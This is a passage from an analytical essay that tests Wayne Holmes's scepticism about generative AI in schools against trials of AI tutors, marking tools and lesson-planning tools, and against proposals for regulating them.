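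More accurate marking would not remove every objection, because teachers also learn about their students by reading their work. In *Auto and Teacher Marking in Online Assessments*, published by England's National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a teacher sees from a correct mathematics answer that the pupil understands the problem but needs a more efficient method. An automatic marker that only recorded the answer as correct would miss this. In a study by Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025), 12 teachers who tried an AI feedback tool thought it could save time and make feedback less subjective, but they feared for their relationships with students and for their own skills. A teacher can avoid some of these problems by reading the work as well as using the tool, but then the tool saves less time.

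## Why does he oppose rapid adoption, and does the evidence support him?

Holmes says nobody has shown that AI helps pupils learn more or gives teachers less to do, which are the main reasons schools adopt it. He also thinks the tools would narrow education even if they worked as promised.

### Is there independent evidence at scale?

Holmes hasn't always made this claim equally strongly. In the union report, he described the evidence as "limited". In 2024, he and Zhgenti wrote that there was "almost no" evidence, and he told Ross that year that there was none.

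"None" was wrong. In 2014 John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines a textbook with an adaptive tutoring system. They randomly assigned 147 schools in seven US states to use the course or continue as before. The course made no measurable difference in the first year. In the second, high-school students who took it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

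RAND neither made nor sold the course, so its trial is the kind of evidence Holmes asks for. But it is one trial of one product, which is consistent with his claim that there is "almost no" independent evidence. The result also supports his distrust of short tests, since a one-year trial would have found no effect.

Evidence also supports his distrust of tests by a tool's makers. In 2020 Rebecca Wolf and colleagues compared evaluations of American educational programmes and found substantially larger reported effects in evaluations that developers had carried out or commissioned than in independent ones.

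Among studies of GenAI, a trial in Nigeria comes closest to meeting his standard. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank reported in 2025 on a six-week after-school programme in Benin City. Secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Students randomly offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those not offered one.

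The World Bank's researchers were assessing a programme that the Bank had helped to organise, although the Bank doesn't sell Copilot. The comparison group also got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from six more weeks of English with a teacher present. The paper equates the overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is high partly because the calculation assumes that students gain little in an ordinary year.

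Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, also in 2025, found a larger effect in a study of 194 physics students. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class where students solved problems together. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice as large, and students typically spent less time on it. The study was careful, but it is the kind Holmes complains about. The researchers had designed the tutor themselves, the study covered only two lessons, and students took the test straight afterwards.

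Neither trial lasted long enough to show what happens to students' wellbeing or independence over several years. According to the European Commission's summary of his 2026 interview, Holmes thinks people must decide whether effectiveness includes these outcomes before they can call a tool effective.

*AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (Leaton Gray, 2026) describes the EdTech Testbed, a £24 million government programme that will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges in England. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools, is running it with the Department for Education. The programme could provide much of the evidence Holmes demands.

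Leaton Gray doubts it will answer the most important question, which is how children develop when they no longer need to do certain tasks themselves. A trial can measure wellbeing or friendships if its designers choose to, but it can't easily follow children for ten years, and ministers want to know what works much sooner.

### Do students do worse when they lose the model?

In the IE talk, Holmes claimed that people learn faster with a large language model but get worse results without it. The closest match is an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025.

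In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but the researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct answers and advice from teachers, and had instructed it to offer hints without giving away the solution.

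| Practice with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students had simply asked GPT Base for the answers, and its users didn't realise that they had learned less.

This supports the second half of Holmes's claim, at least for a tool that gives students the answers. It gives less support to the first half, because the 48% gain was in practice scores while students had help, which isn't the same as learning faster. Holmes therefore concedes more than he needs to. He also didn't mention that GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm. But although its users' practice scores more than doubled, they did no better in the exam, so the experiment isn't strong evidence for AI tutors either.

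In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result with adults. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who let it write the code. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI models and so presumably had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

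The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* also warns that GenAI can improve students' performance on a task without improving their learning.

These experiments tested what people failed to learn in a session or two, but Holmes worries most about habitual over-reliance that weakens a person's skills over months or years. He told Ross that this was already happening to doctors who used AI to read scans. The clearest evidence came a year later, from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors working without the AI detected at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

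The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also concerns people losing a skill they had already mastered. Pupils might fare worse, because they may never acquire the skill, or better, because a school can still make them practise without AI.

### Does AI save teachers' time?

Holmes says it is a myth that technology saves teachers time. He traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who claimed in the 1950s that his teaching machine would do this. According to Holmes, no technology since then has saved teachers time, and those who use generative AI now have to write several prompts, worry about pupils' data and rewrite the output to suit their own class.

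The EEF published a direct test in December 2024. For the trial, NFER randomly assigned 68 English secondary schools to have their science teachers, 259 in all, plan lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 either with ChatGPT and a short guide or without GenAI. Teachers with ChatGPT spent about 56 minutes a week planning these lessons, 31% less than the roughly 81 minutes the others spent. A panel of teachers compared samples of the materials and found no difference in quality.

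The planning time included writing prompts and correcting the output, so this result contradicts Holmes's claim that AI saves no time. The figures for Queen Mary's marking tool also contradict it. But the saving in planning time was modest, since twenty-five minutes is less than 1% of a fifty-hour week. A teacher who planned every lesson this way might save more.

The teachers in the trial recorded their own times and knew which group they were in. Nobody measured whether pupils learned as much, and a trial lasting a few months can't show whether teachers get worse at planning, as Holmes and Zhgenti fear. They think the risk is greatest for teachers whose first language isn't one of the world's dominant ones.

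Larger figures deserve more suspicion. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, but the survey had no comparison group. People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial that year by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

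Holmes would do better to ask what teachers do with the time they save. If a teacher spends 25 fewer minutes on worksheets and 25 more talking to pupils, the pupils probably benefit, even though the working week is no shorter. Nobody benefits if the teacher spends that time checking a company's privacy policy.

### Different routes to the same end point

Holmes draws on the philosopher Gert Biesta, who says education has three functions. Qualification means acquiring knowledge and skills. Socialisation means becoming part of a society, with its culture and politics. Individuation, which Biesta prefers to call subjectification, means becoming a person who thinks and acts independently. In the union report, Holmes argued that developers of AI for education had concentrated on qualification and almost entirely ignored the other two.

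His main example is "personalised learning". Much of AIED has tried to imitate a private tutor, inspired by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 claim that one-to-one tuition raised results by two standard deviations. Later trials found much smaller effects, averaging 0.37 standard deviations in a 2020 review by Andre Nickow and colleagues. Holmes objects that the different paths in an adaptive tutoring system all lead to the same prespecified outcomes. He thinks real personalisation would help pupils achieve their own goals.

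He complains that these tools are too individual, because pupils work alone, and also not individual enough, because pupils work towards identical goals. Valencia International reports that, in a talk in Spain, he described classes with thirty computers where students look at their screens and ignore one another.

But governments and exam boards set the end point, not the software, and a human teacher preparing a class for an exam is also leading every pupil to the same one. Some common goals are worth having, since a school that let a child choose not to learn to read would be failing that child. Holmes's argument is therefore partly about standardised curricula, which AI can make more efficient but didn't create.

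This argument also fits adaptive tutors better than ChatGPT. A pupil who is curious about beetles or medieval ships can ask ChatGPT about them for as long as the interest lasts. Those conversations don't follow a route to a prespecified outcome, although they fall short of individuation in Biesta's sense, which needs people to argue with and decisions that matter.

### Who would keep the human teachers?

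Holmes fears that richer communities will keep human teaching. This concern dates back to at least 2024, when he and Zhgenti suggested that the digital divide might flip and leave poorer children with "robo-teachers".

The fear is plausible. Leaton Gray writes that British ministers envisage AI tutoring for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. England's National Tutoring Programme, which had subsidised human tutors after the pandemic, ended in 2024, so pupils who might once have had a human tutor could now get software instead.

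Yet most disadvantaged pupils have no tutor for AI to replace, and UNESCO estimates that the world needs 44 million more teachers by 2030. Holmes said in Spain that there weren't enough qualified teachers. The Nigerian trial compared AI-supported lessons with no extra lessons, which is the choice many children face. But its evidence on inequality is mixed, because students who started with better results gained more. Governments could also use a successful programme as a reason not to train teachers, and a six-week trial can't rule that out.

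### A more hopeful view

Rose Luckin, who works at the same UCL laboratory as Holmes, wants many of the same safeguards for a different reason. In *Exploring the future of learning* (2024), an interview by Jürgen Rudolph and colleagues, she said she had co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education because she feared a scandal would turn people against the technology, and learners, teachers and parents would lose its "great benefits".

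Luckin agrees with Holmes that writing is a way of learning, and she finds the idea of AI taking over her own writing meaningless. She tells schools to start from an educational challenge rather than the technology. But she would then run small tests, learn from them and build up to a pilot. Her EDUCATE programme trained more than 360 companies to define the outcome they wanted and collect evidence about their own products.

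Holmes would discount such evidence because the companies stand to gain from it. But a small test with the developer can expose a bad design before anyone spends millions on an independent trial. Luckin's experience also supports one of his worries. She admits that the programme never built equally close relationships with teachers, who were too busy and couldn't risk using half-finished software in a difficult class.

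### What Holmes would do instead

Holmes thinks schools should ask whether, when and on what terms to use GenAI, and should start with a problem in education before looking for a solution. In Spain, he used the term "technosolutionism" for starting with a solution and then looking for a problem.

He also wants people to stay in control. Valencia International quotes him comparing the right arrangement to a centaur, with a human head and AI for the body. His example was a Chinese platform that he likes. A pupil who doesn't understand something leaves the lesson and types the topic into an app, and the AI finds a teacher to explain it. This keeps the human relationship, but it requires spare teachers.

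In 2024 Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford reported a trial with 900 online tutors and 1,800 pupils from underserved American communities. Some of the tutors had an AI assistant that suggested what to say next, which they could use or ignore. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than the other tutors' pupils, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Wang's team built the assistant, so the trial doesn't meet Holmes's standard of independence, but it suggests that his "centaur", a human working with AI, can be effective.

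His most demanding proposal is to test AI tools as regulators test medicines, for safety as well as efficacy, before children use them. This is difficult because companies keep replacing their models, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The trials in Nigeria, Turkey and at Harvard all used GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, and the design determined whether students ended up worse off. This suggests that researchers could test designs and repeat the tests when the model changes.

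Delay can also harm students, because a school that puts off adopting AI can't stop them from using it. If the school waits years for proof that a hint-giving tutor is safe, its pupils may spend those years using ordinary ChatGPT, which is much like the version that did harm in Turkey. Holmes's case is stronger for tools that a school makes compulsory. A Council of Europe policy brief points out that students in compulsory education can't meaningfully opt out.

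Some of these ideas appear in the guidance that Holmes drafted with UNESCO's Fengchun Miao, published in September 2023. It was UNESCO's first on GenAI in education, according to IRCAI's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023). It sets out steps for governments to regulate GenAI, recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with it, and advises institutions to check that tools are ethically and educationally suitable before adopting them. The guidance is only advice and assumes that countries will use GenAI if they can do so safely, so it is more accommodating than Holmes often is when he speaks for himself.

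The Council of Europe's policy brief proposes a legally binding instrument on AI in education. Holmes and Zhgenti expected it to draw on the medical model and, if agreed, to apply to all 46 member states. However, a Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

As of late 2026, there is no instrument to ratify. A committee of fifteen members appointed by governments began work on one in January, according to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for a proposal for a draft instrument, but in March the committee's parent body approved a revised work plan. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026) gives November 2027 as the expected date for the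 final outputs, but no separate date for the instrument.

The principal drafter is Mark Leiser, a specialist in digital regulation. Riga Graduate School of Law's undated announcement, *RGSL experts contribute to Council of Europe work on regulating AI*, describes the legal analysis and drafting as work he has yet to do. Governments will decide the final form. Even if the committee keeps to its new timetable, it will finish five years after ChatGPT's release.
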